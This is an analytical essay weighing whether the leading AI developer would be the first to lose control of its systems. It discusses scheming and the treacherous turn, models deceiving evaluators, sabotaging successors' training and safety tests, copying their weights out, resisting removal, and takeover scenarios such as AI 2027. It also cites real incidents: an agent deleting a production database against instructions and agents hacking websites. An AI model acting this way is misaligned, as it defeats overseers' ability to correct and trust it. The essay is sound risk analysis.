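# Whether the leading AI developer is the first to face loss of control

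## What the claim says, and who counts as the leader

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These systems write software, work through long computer tasks with little supervision, and do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. The leader is the developer with the most capable system at a given time, whether or not it has released that system. A follower reaches a given level of capability later, and the lead is the time between the leader reaching that level and the next developer reaching it.

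The claim starts from the premise that more capable AI systems are also more dangerous. If so, the leading developer meets the dangers before anyone else, usually inside the company and before any customer has used the system. Some people conclude that the AI race may end with a system that nobody controls, and that the company that built it will be the first to find out. This differs from the common worry that the wrong company or country will win the race.

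### Internal deployment, misalignment and loss of control

AI companies normally use a new model internally before selling it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and they think it likely that a growing number will never be released outside the company. An internal version may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get, and companies have a strong reason to use it for AI research, their most valuable work. Outsiders learn little about internal deployment, as the report acknowledges.

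A system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developer did not intend. Many cases are mundane, such as a model that cheats to get a high score on a test when its user wanted the task done. People worry most about scheming, in which a system pursues misaligned goals covertly and strategically, so it would behave well as long as it thought somebody was watching.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Read literally, that definition already covers the cheating model. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, requires "no clear path to regaining control", which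 rules out nearly every incident so far.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), a partly overlapping team at Apollo Research, tried to settle the matter by sorting events into three degrees. Deviation, the mildest, causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. One of their examples is a coding agent that wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. Their example is a published scenario called CyberChain Reaction, in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. Strict loss of control is permanent and of the greatest possible severity, with human extinction as the standard example.

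Stix and colleagues set the boundaries by monetary cost. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and could estimate the cost of 12. All 12 exceeded $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Eight were bounded and four were strict. They conclude that deviation is not loss of control proper, and that no event up to 2025 had crossed the threshold.

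This scale is useful, but it measures damage rather than control. Even the measure of damage is cruder than it looks, because the graph behind the three degrees has separate axes for severity and persistence but derives both from the same dollar estimate. If a system copied itself onto servers abroad and did nothing else for a year, nobody would control it, yet it would score close to zero. The evaluation organisation METR would call this a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, whatever they do next. Stix and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and call loss of control a creeping problem because people may be unable to tell when they lost control. This complicates any claim about who loses control *first*, since the first company to suffer visible damage need not be the first to lose control of a system.

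### Four claims in one

The argument about the leader contains four claims:

1. The leader meets dangerous capabilities before anyone else does.
2. It meets them inside the company, before release.
3. The leader is the first to lose control.
4. The system, and not the company, then becomes the dominant party.

People often conflate these claims, so the first makes the others seem plausible even though each needs its own support. Suppose company A trains a model in March that can break into well-defended computer networks, and company B does so in July. A keeps its model on isolated machines and has staff review what it does. B, in a hurry to catch up, connects its model to customers' servers with hardly any monitoring, and in August the model copies itself to machines that B cannot reach. Claim 1 is true in this example because A faced the danger first, but claim 3 is false because B lost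 control first.

In another version of the story, A's model escapes in April. Copies of it run on rented servers for two weeks and cause several billion dollars in damage before the hosting companies find them and cut them off. This is a bounded loss of control at the leading company, so claim 3 is true. But the copies never had more money, computing power or allies than the people hunting them, and B, four months behind A, still controls its own models, so no system has become dominant. Claim 4 requires the escaped system to have a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to dominate all rivals, which escaping does not by itself provide.

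Claim 2 is somewhat separate from the others because it concerns where to look for trouble and does little to identify which company would face it first. If it is true of leaders, it is probably true of followers too, because they also use their models internally before selling them. It could also be wrong, since a danger could stay hidden through months of internal use and appear only when millions of customers try things that no employee thought of.

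Claim 1 would be true by definition if capability were a single quantity, since the leader has the most capable system and dangerous capabilities are capabilities. But a developer can lead overall and trail in a particular skill, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. If the danger comes from skill with software, the company to watch was Anthropic, which ranked second overall.

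### Why the leader is hard to identify

Epoch AI has the best figures on how often the leading model changes. Its Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, and Epoch counted how many days each record-setting model held the top score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

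Companies have led for longer than the seven-week median suggests, because Epoch counted models, not companies, and a company's top model is often replaced by another of its own. OpenAI's o1-mini took the top place in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it. OpenAI therefore led for 194 days, which Epoch counted as two leads of about three months each. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro was likewise replaced by its GPT-5, and then GPT-5 by GPT-5 Pro.

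Some of the changes at the top, however, were too small to be meaningful. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a new leader, even one well inside the margin of error, and it periodically refits the whole index as new models and tests come in. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch's own analysis lists GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader, with 161.29 points to Fable 5's 161.00, and each score has an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. The refitting probably explains the reversal. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranked first in June depended on the week, and they were best regarded as level.

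*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) published that analysis in early July 2026, and the top place has changed hands since. GPT-6 Astra later scored 166. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists those two models as the top two on the index, so Anthropic and OpenAI were again together at the top.

Other measures bring in other companies. Three rankings from November 2026 had three different winners:

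- Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, has Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in first place on an index of benchmark results, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 had only just passed the Google model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.
- On Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall in the week of 9 to 15 November, as IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported. The overall top ten did not include a single OpenAI model.
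- Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology. They also call it bad at software engineering.

The three rankings differ partly because Arena lists a new model only after enough people have voted on it, and partly because they measure different things. IT之家 warns that Arena's votes record what users like, which is a poor guide to what a system could do if it escaped human control.

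A bigger problem is that rankings mostly cover models that outsiders can use. The leader is the developer with the most capable system, whether or not that system has been released, and the argument about loss of control is mainly about unreleased systems. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, marked as unreleased, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but gives no score for either. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and selected partners were already using it to do so before any public release. Epoch's scores for that spring put OpenAI first, but they can't establish whether it really was. A company with a much stronger unreleased model would look, from outside, the same as one with no new model.

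It is easier to tell the leading group from the companies behind it than to rank the companies within it. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153 on Epoch's index, about what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored on its release the previous November. A six-month gap is large enough to remain clear despite a good deal of measurement error. Comparing the leading group with the rest can therefore be informative even when the order within the group is uncertain, but a two-point lead on an index is too small to establish which company is the leader.

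### The opposing view, and what could settle the matter

Critics can accept claims 1 and 2 and still reject the third. They argue that leaders are best placed to correct problems because they see them earliest and have the most people and money to work on them. On this view, the first to fail is more likely to be a less careful follower that reaches the same capability a little later and cuts corners to catch up.

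The two sides therefore disagree mostly about claim 3, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. There are theoretical reasons why being ahead might lead to losing control. Researchers can make these reasons precise with formal models, for example by assigning each developer a hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that a failure occurs, given that it has not occurred yet) and calculating who is likely to fail first. The results are only as reliable as the rates used, which can be checked against the record of how quickly leaders and followers have noticed and repaired faults.

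Controlled tests that give stronger and weaker models the same task are relevant to claim 1 and to the part of claim 3 that assumes stronger models are harder to control. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes these tests less reliable because it can change how the model behaves. More capable models may well be better at recognizing tests.

The best evidence for claim 2 comes from the incidents of 2026, for which the date and company are known, from outside inspections, and from the companies' own figures on internal use. Those figures also indicate the extent of the handoff, which is the transfer of AI research work, review and decisions from staff to AI agents. The incidents are also evidence for claim 3, though a deviation at the leading company is weaker evidence than a bounded loss of control would be.

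The only evidence on claim 4 comes from theory and formal models, because no AI system has come to dominate its rivals. An incident that ended when engineers switched the system off is at most evidence about claim 3.

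## The argument from being ahead to losing control

The theoretical case that the leader will lose control first has five premises:

1. Beyond some point, AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable.
2. The leader reaches each level of capability before anyone else.
3. It uses each new system internally first, above all for AI research.
4. Nobody has yet tried out safeguards on a system of that level.
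5. A misaligned system that does a company's research can take over the resources that made the company the leader.

The conclusion also requires the system to be misaligned, which none of the five establishes. Establishing that requires a separate argument about how companies train their models, and much of the disagreement is about that argument.

Most of the list applies to followers too, but the leader differs in two ways. It has no one else's mistakes to learn from, which makes failure more likely. No other developer has an equally capable system that could help contain the leader's, which makes a failure harder to reverse and therefore easier for the system to turn into dominance.

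### Frontrunners and the treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known early form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One chapter asks whether a single project could get far enough ahead to have a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to that chapter, Katja Grace (2014) summarises his answer as being that it depends on the gap in capability between the leading project and the next. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. Even a lead that short could be enough for world domination if progress accelerates as AI improves, because the leader would advance much further in the same few months. A project that started just behind could then still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence.

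The argument about frontrunners depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, and a modest speed-up gives it little support. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that a given result needs a third of the computing power a year later. They then suppose that an internal AI researcher raises the yearly gain to ninefold. A threefold gain would then take half a year, since $9^{1/2} = 3$. A company seven weeks ahead would be fourteen weeks ahead, measured at the old pace, which is a better lead but hardly a decisive one. If AI made research twenty times faster, seven weeks would be worth more than two and a half years.

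Bostrom also explained why the leader might not notice the danger in advance. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a scenario in which, over some years, driverless trucks crash and military drones hit civilians. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude, on good evidence, that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group tests a much more general system in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), sees it behave better as it gets smarter, and lets it out.

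The trend could reverse at that point. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". People would stop a weak system that openly acted on misaligned goals, so it does better to cooperate until it is strong enough to win before acting on them. He calls this change in behaviour the treacherous turn.

The turn need not follow a long-standing plan. Bostrom's example is a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it gives useful answers and earns money, because those are the only methods it has. Then it becomes capable enough to discover that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal has not changed, and there was no deception to detect before that discovery.

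Bostrom's account qualifies the premise that danger grows with capability. Below the turning point, the weaker system may be the more dangerous one because it makes more mistakes, so a follower could do more harm than the leader. The theory is hard to test, since an aligned system and a misaligned one that was waiting to act would behave equally well. But unless progress is extremely fast, there should be a period when systems are capable enough to try to escape control but not capable enough to succeed. Failed attempts during that period would support Bostrom's account, and a long absence of them would count against it.

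### How ordinary training could produce a misaligned system

Bostrom's excerpt barely explains why a real company would end up with a misaligned system. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes a mechanism. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a huge variety of tasks and rewards it when human evaluators approve of its work. Evaluators make systematic mistakes, so a misleading answer sometimes gets more reward than an honest one. If Alex understands how its training works, the most rewarding strategy is to look safe at all times and deceive people whenever that increases its reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". More careful evaluators would help less than one might hope, because they would mainly change which deceptions work.

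Magma loses control of Alex once it puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to work on research and development. The copies design better chips, earn money to buy more chips, and improve their own software. The work becomes too fast and unfamiliar for staff to judge individual decisions, so they reward broad results such as rising profits. Eventually the copies would get more reward by seizing control of the reward process than by continuing to please people. Cotra thinks most other goals Alex might have acquired would also be better served by seizing control.

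Cotra also considers what happens if the copies try this too early and Magma catches them. The obvious response is to penalise the behaviour in training. She expects this to make Alex more patient, so that detectable misbehaviour becomes rare and the warning signs disappear. If she is right, the period of failed attempts might not protect anyone, because training could remove the evidence of the problem without fixing it.

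Cotra thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training keeps working at larger scale, and safety efforts cover little beyond everyday misbehaviour. She adopted the assumptions about racing and weak safety efforts as a starting point, without claiming they are true.

The assumption about safety efforts matters most to the question of who fails first, because critics say it doesn't hold for the leading companies, which they argue do far more than the basics. Magma also has no named rival, so Cotra's account applies to whichever company first combines that level of capability with poor safeguards, and that company could be a follower.

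### Danger before release

Testing a model just before release comes too late for several dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) compares such testing to crash-testing cars, an approach that makes sense for products that mainly endanger the customer. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still on the developer's machines. Thieves could steal it, or employees could misuse it. A misaligned model could sabotage research, copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside computers, and gather human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen even during training.

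As METR points out, somebody can steal a model's weights for as long as a company keeps them, even if the company has stopped using the model. A thief would then have the leader's capabilities without the leader's monitoring or experience. The world's most capable model could therefore escape human control at a company, or in a country, that was never in the lead.

Stix and colleagues examined what an AI system used inside a company could access. A system that helps build its successor needs computing power, access to the company's code and permission to change it. Without limits, it may also be able to alter its own weights or the software that monitors it. Each of these permissions makes the system more useful, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to grant them.

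The worked example begins with a harmless instruction to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, and its delighted developers give it more resources and freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow the work down. When the system quietly gets round one of them, the research speeds up, which reinforces the behavior. In the extreme case, gaining power and avoiding oversight become goals in themselves, even though nobody gave the system a bad goal. The example assumes that the developers miss every evasion, which is a strong assumption. But it makes it plausible that good results would lead a successful company to supervise its AI less.

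The same report gives a reason to think that safeguards will be untried. A company that uses AI to do its research wants to replace each system as soon as a better one exists. If the research accelerates, the company has less time to check each system, while the amount to check grows.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) connects the risk to the size of the lead, though it discusses states rather than companies. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and the paper accepts this for the sake of argument. If so, losing control would be catastrophic, because a system able to overpower the world's armies could also overpower the state that built it.

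The assumption that the system would be decisive also implies a higher risk of losing control of it. To be decisive, it would have to beat every other advanced AI system and any plausible coalition of AI systems and armies. That is hard to imagine unless capabilities had improved too fast for rivals to keep up, which would have left control researchers equally little time to develop their methods. Racing makes this worse by drawing money and people away from control research, an effect that some have tried to quantify with formal race models.

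Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. They show that it is inconsistent to regard a lead as decisive while treating the risk of losing control as a side issue. Their argument hardly applies to a company that expects its lead to bring only a few months of extra sales. It also suggests that leads of a few weeks, like most of those in Epoch AI's figures, are too short to be decisive unless progress becomes much faster.

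### The misalignment cycle

One misaligned model does not amount to a company that has lost control of its research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe how the first could lead to the second, and call the process a misalignment cycle. It would work like this:

1. A company trains a misaligned model, and its tests fail to reveal the problem.
2. The company puts copies of the model to work on AI research, with much the same access as an employee.
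3. The copies influence the training of the next model. They might tamper with its training data, or with the reward model, a separate model that scores its answers during training. They might also do deliberately poor work on research into misalignment.
4. The copies help to test the next model too, and they distort the results so that it appears safe.
5. The company puts the new model to work with too few safeguards. The new model is more capable than the one before, and the cycle repeats.

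People would find it increasingly hard to interrupt the cycle. Staff mainly see what AI reviewers pass on, and there is so much output that they may approve work they don't understand. Once agents also choose the research priorities, staff may not even know what the work is for. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this could start with today's agents, without any runaway acceleration. According to the companies' own figures, agents already do much of the work.

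A misaligned model would find it much harder to pass its goals on to its successor than to spoil a test, however. Nobody knows how to train a model that reliably pursues the goals its developer chose, and the misaligned model would face the same problem. If it tampered with the successor's training data, it might produce a model that is misaligned in a quite different way and has no reason to cooperate with it.

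The cycle has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, each generation of models simply fails to find the faults in the next, which would be enough for a company to lose control of its models. In the strong version, every generation works toward the goals of the first. Only the strong version seems able to lead to a single dominant system, because successive models keep working on one plan.

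The sabotage also has to go unnoticed each time. If a company had a one-in-five chance of catching it in each generation, it would have about a two-in-three chance of catching it within five generations. In practice the chance per generation would change, falling if models became better at hiding the sabotage and rising if staff learned what to look for.

### What a system would need in order to dominate

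An AI system that had compromised a research department would still need far more to become dominant: its own weights, computing power to run them, a way to avoid being shut down, and people or machines to act for it in the physical world.

The leading developer's machines hold the most capable model weights in existence, and agents that do AI research may well be able to copy them.

The leader also has a great deal of computing power, but the system can use most of it only by staying in the company's data centres, where people can cut the power. Copies that move to rented servers lose access to nearly all of the company's chips. Stix and colleagues consider a system that stays, gains full administrative control of the data centres and runs hidden research projects there. METR's concern about copied weights is closer to the case of a system that leaves.

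Being ahead gives the company a reason to hesitate before shutting the system down, though it doesn't prevent a shutdown. If the company is seven weeks ahead, a two-month halt would erase its lead, so its managers will want strong evidence before they order one. To avoid a halt, a scheming system would only have to keep the evidence ambiguous.

Being ahead gives a company little that a follower lacks in the way of people and machines. A large AI company has staff, customers and government contacts whom a persuasive system could use, but so does the company in second place. Cotra imagines her copies sending out chip designs, financial transactions and orders for synthetic DNA, all of which outsiders would have to carry out. Readers of Grace's guide argued about the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Some took the conquest as proof that a small group with better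 technology can defeat millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had help from epidemics and many local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, answered that an AI system would find local allies too. Perhaps it would, but then its success would depend on how divided its opponents were, which has nothing to do with the size of a company's lead.

Grace adds that copies of one model could together do more work than all of humanity and still not dominate, if different people direct them towards different ends. Selling a model widely tends to split up its copies in this way, while keeping it inside one company leaves them all working on the same project. This is another reason to worry more about internal deployment than about release.

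### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, combines most of these ideas. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its best models for its own research, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival. Stix and colleagues cite its estimates that AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% by early 2026, and that a year later AI systems doing research are almost as good as the best human research engineers.

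By September 2027 a misaligned model called Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research. Staff find signs that it has sabotaged alignment research and is planning to make its successor serve Agent-4's goals, which is the strong version of the misalignment cycle. The news leaks, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide what to do while DeepCent is about two months behind.

In one branch, the committee carries on. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, much as Cotra expected a company to do. Agent-4 then builds a successor loyal to it. The successor makes itself indispensable to the company, the government and the armed forces, and makes a deal with DeepCent's system, which is also misaligned. Once robots can run the economy without people, the AI systems kill nearly everyone.

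In the other branch, OpenBrain uses its lead to correct the problem. It cuts off the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers and confirms the deception. It then shuts Agent-4 down and uses an older model to develop successors whose reasoning people can read. The American government makes this feasible by giving OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic competitors. Humans stay in control, though in practice only a very small group of them does.

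Both branches start with the same company, the same misaligned model and the same two-month lead. Being ahead exposes OpenBrain to the danger first, but the outcome depends on how the committee uses the time, and two months would not have been enough without the extra computing power. Even in the bad branch, the leader's system has to bargain with the follower's system, so its dominance is weaker than the kind Bostrom described.

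None of this is evidence that such events are likely. The writers chose how Agent-4 would behave, and each detail they added made the story more vivid but the whole sequence less probable. A scenario can show that a set of premises fits together and provide dated, checkable predictions. In early 2026 the writers graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the events of September 2027 would happen around the end of 2028. Slower progress would make a two-month lead less valuable and leave more time to find faults. The grades are not evidence about whether a system like Agent-4 would be misaligned or whether it would win.

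### Could rivals and governments contain it?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano contributed a still-good objection to Grace's guide. New technologies usually spread. A small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually gains more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased a similar view, that other projects will always be only slightly weaker than the frontrunner and that coalitions will form to counterbalance it.

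Christiano's figure depends on the size of the team. By the same reasoning, a company that spends a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase, which is still enormous but no longer absurd. Katzke and Futerman answer the rest of the objection by arguing that rivals have no time to respond if capabilities jump suddenly. They accept that if a leader pulled away gradually, rivals would have time to spy or intervene, and the leader's technology would probably spread in the meantime.

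Another reply is that a system does not need to outproduce the world if it can steal what it needs or disable the armed forces. Christiano doubted this in the discussion. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to go on stealing without serious repercussions. He also expected the world to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. But to prepare, governments would need to know what the leading companies have, and internal deployment makes that difficult.

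As long as leads last only weeks, the possibility that the leader's system could be contained is a strong reason to doubt that it would dominate, but not a strong reason to doubt that the leader would be the first to lose control.

### Could control erode everywhere at once?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system escaping. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests, and people have less influence over them through votes and purchases. This can happen even if each replacement is sensible and every system does exactly what its owner asked. People would end up with little influence, and nobody could say which company lost control or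 when.

If events go this way, it hardly matters who the leader is, because followers also sell AI that is cheap and good enough to replace people throughout an economy. The best reply is that both processes could happen, and that the gradual one would probably reach the leading AI companies early. When staff in a research department approve code they can't follow and AI reviewers decide what they see, they are already losing influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe for society as a whole.

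The reply still places the leader among the first to face loss of control, but it considerably weakens the claim that the leader would be the very first. Several companies could be gradually losing control at the same time, and it would be hard to date the loss at any of them.

### Could the system be well aligned, or easy to catch?

Cotra discusses several arguments that capable systems might be well aligned by default. Honesty might be a simpler strategy to learn than deception, and training rewards helpfulness from the start, before a model is capable of deceiving anyone. She agrees that this makes a drive to help people more likely than a completely random goal. But training also rewards many other drives early on. Once a model can earn more reward by deceiving people, even one with a drive to help has to do so or lose reward, so its behaviour in training no longer distinguishes it from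 models with other drives.

A related argument is that most people have moral scruples, so most capable AI systems might have them too. Cotra replies that people living under the near-absolute control of others with different values would not have to be psychopaths to rebel.

Her replies are convincing only if training regularly rewards deception that evaluators fail to notice. She accepts that honesty and deception would tie if honesty always earned as much reward, although she still leans towards expecting deception. Pistillo and colleagues note that misaligned agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies in 2026, which makes the strict form of the optimistic view hard to hold. But breaking into a website is very different from concealing a plan across several generations of models. Systems could be misaligned often enough to cause trouble and still lack the stable, hidden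 goals that the more pessimistic versions of the argument require.

Capability should improve detection as well. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software should also be good at finding sabotage, and the leader has the best such model. But if the leader uses its newest model to monitor other copies of the same model, a fault they share may go unreported. If it uses an older model that it trusts more, the monitor is less capable than the system it monitors. Even a fault that is discovered may mislead engineers. Bostrom suggested that a system might malfunction on purpose, in a way that leads them to a reassuring but false conclusion and makes them trust the next system more.

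A follower can sometimes avoid this choice by using a stronger model that the leader has already released to inspect its own model. This is one of the few theoretical reasons to expect the leader to fail first, apart from the fact that it arrives first. The follower benefits only if it does the inspection, and a company in a hurry may skip it.

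## Formal models of who fails first

Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of AI races that quantify the trade-off between the leader's longer exposure to dangerous systems and the follower's haste. Most of these models address how likely a disaster is rather than which developer causes it, so what they imply about claim 3 (that the leader is the first to lose control) depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

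### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise ends in disaster.

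A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. A team with $e = 0$ does not mind who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by $D$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below $s - D$. It would then win, but its project would succeed with a probability of only about $s - D$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $1 - e$ with probability $s$, which is worth $s(1 - e)$ on average. So it stays behind as long as

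$$s(1 - e) \ge s - D, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s \le D/e.$$

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the race, which is $s = \min(1, D/e)$. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. With a lead of 0.6, its safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. Once the lead reaches 0.8, the leader can take every precaution and still win. The lead is measured in units of safety, so the second team could wipe out a lead of 0.2 by giving up 20 percentage points of safety. The model gives no way to convert a lead of seven weeks into a value of $D$.

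In this model, when capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and according to a footnote in the paper, only the winning team can cause a disaster. The leader therefore causes every disaster in this case by assumption, so the model is not evidence that the leader fails first.

In this model, a larger lead makes the leader safer, because the second team has to take a bigger risk to overtake it. The leader becomes reckless when a rival is close behind, which is roughly the situation of today's leading companies.

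The paper does not discuss what the same algebra implies about the follower. In the first example, the leader stops at a safety of 0.25 only because the second team, at 0.05, would win if the leader were any more careful. The follower is more reckless than the leader by exactly $D$, and if it built the AI, the chance of disaster would be 95%. This does no harm in the model because the follower never builds anything, but real followers do build their systems, usually a few months later.

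Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and a high maximum means that skill matters more than risk-taking. For a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give no risk with two teams if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows all the capabilities. With five teams, the risks in these three cases are 60%, 67% and 67%.

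The race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, and also when teams know each other's capabilities. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still. Even a very strong leader cuts corners if it knows the runner-up is close.

Both findings have exceptions. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams reduces the risk, because the winner is unlikely to be weak. For example, with a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

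### Luck, and followers that can cause a disaster

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model to a race in which the weaker side sometimes wins. There are two states, and if $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their scores, the first wins with probability

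$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m(k_1 - k_2))}.$$

The parameter $m$ measures how decisive a small advantage is. At $m = 0$, both states are equally likely to win the race. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 73% of the time at $m = 5$ and almost always at $m = 50$.

The earlier warning that information about rivals' capabilities raises risk is weaker when luck helps determine who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, unless small advantages are highly decisive. With public knowledge, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut their precautions. The first effect is usually larger. Races in which small advantages are more decisive are also usually more dangerous.

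An extension of the model drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The more the losing state affects safety relative to the winner, the more dangerous the race becomes. The paper attributes this to a public-good effect, because a state that takes precautions falls behind in the race but shares the safety benefit with its rival. This suggests that races with capable followers are more dangerous, but it does not show whether a given disaster would start with the follower or the leader.

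*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, separates the two sides more clearly. It models two states that learn about a technology over time and, in each period, can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A state runs a higher risk of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it knows how to build than if it deploys a less powerful one. In the draft's numerical examples, the less powerful version carries a 5% risk. If the most powerful version carried a 20% risk, deploying a basic version of the technology would be a 20% risk for the laggard, which can't build anything more powerful, but only a 5% risk for the leader, which can.

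For any given version of the technology, the leader is the safer developer. But the leader can use its extra knowledge to deploy a more powerful version instead of being more careful. In an example with low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can whenever its risk of disaster is below about 17%. At a 15% risk, the leader goes first and wins with probability 80%, causes a disaster with probability 15%, and achieves nothing with probability 5%. The laggard gets a turn only if the leader achieves nothing, so its chance of causing a disaster in the same period is less than 1%. The leader causes about 95% of the disasters here, but mostly because the more powerful version goes first in the model.

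The laggard's behaviour depends on how far behind it is and how much it minds losing. If it is very weak or only moderately hostile, it waits. If it is hostile and fairly capable, it cuts corners. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. In this case, the risk of a shared disaster falls if the laggard catches up.

Safer technology can also backfire in this model. In the low-enmity example, the laggard stops deploying when the risk of the most powerful version exceeds about 17%, and the leader also holds back when it exceeds about 20%. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 15% would therefore lead both sides to deploy everything they had.

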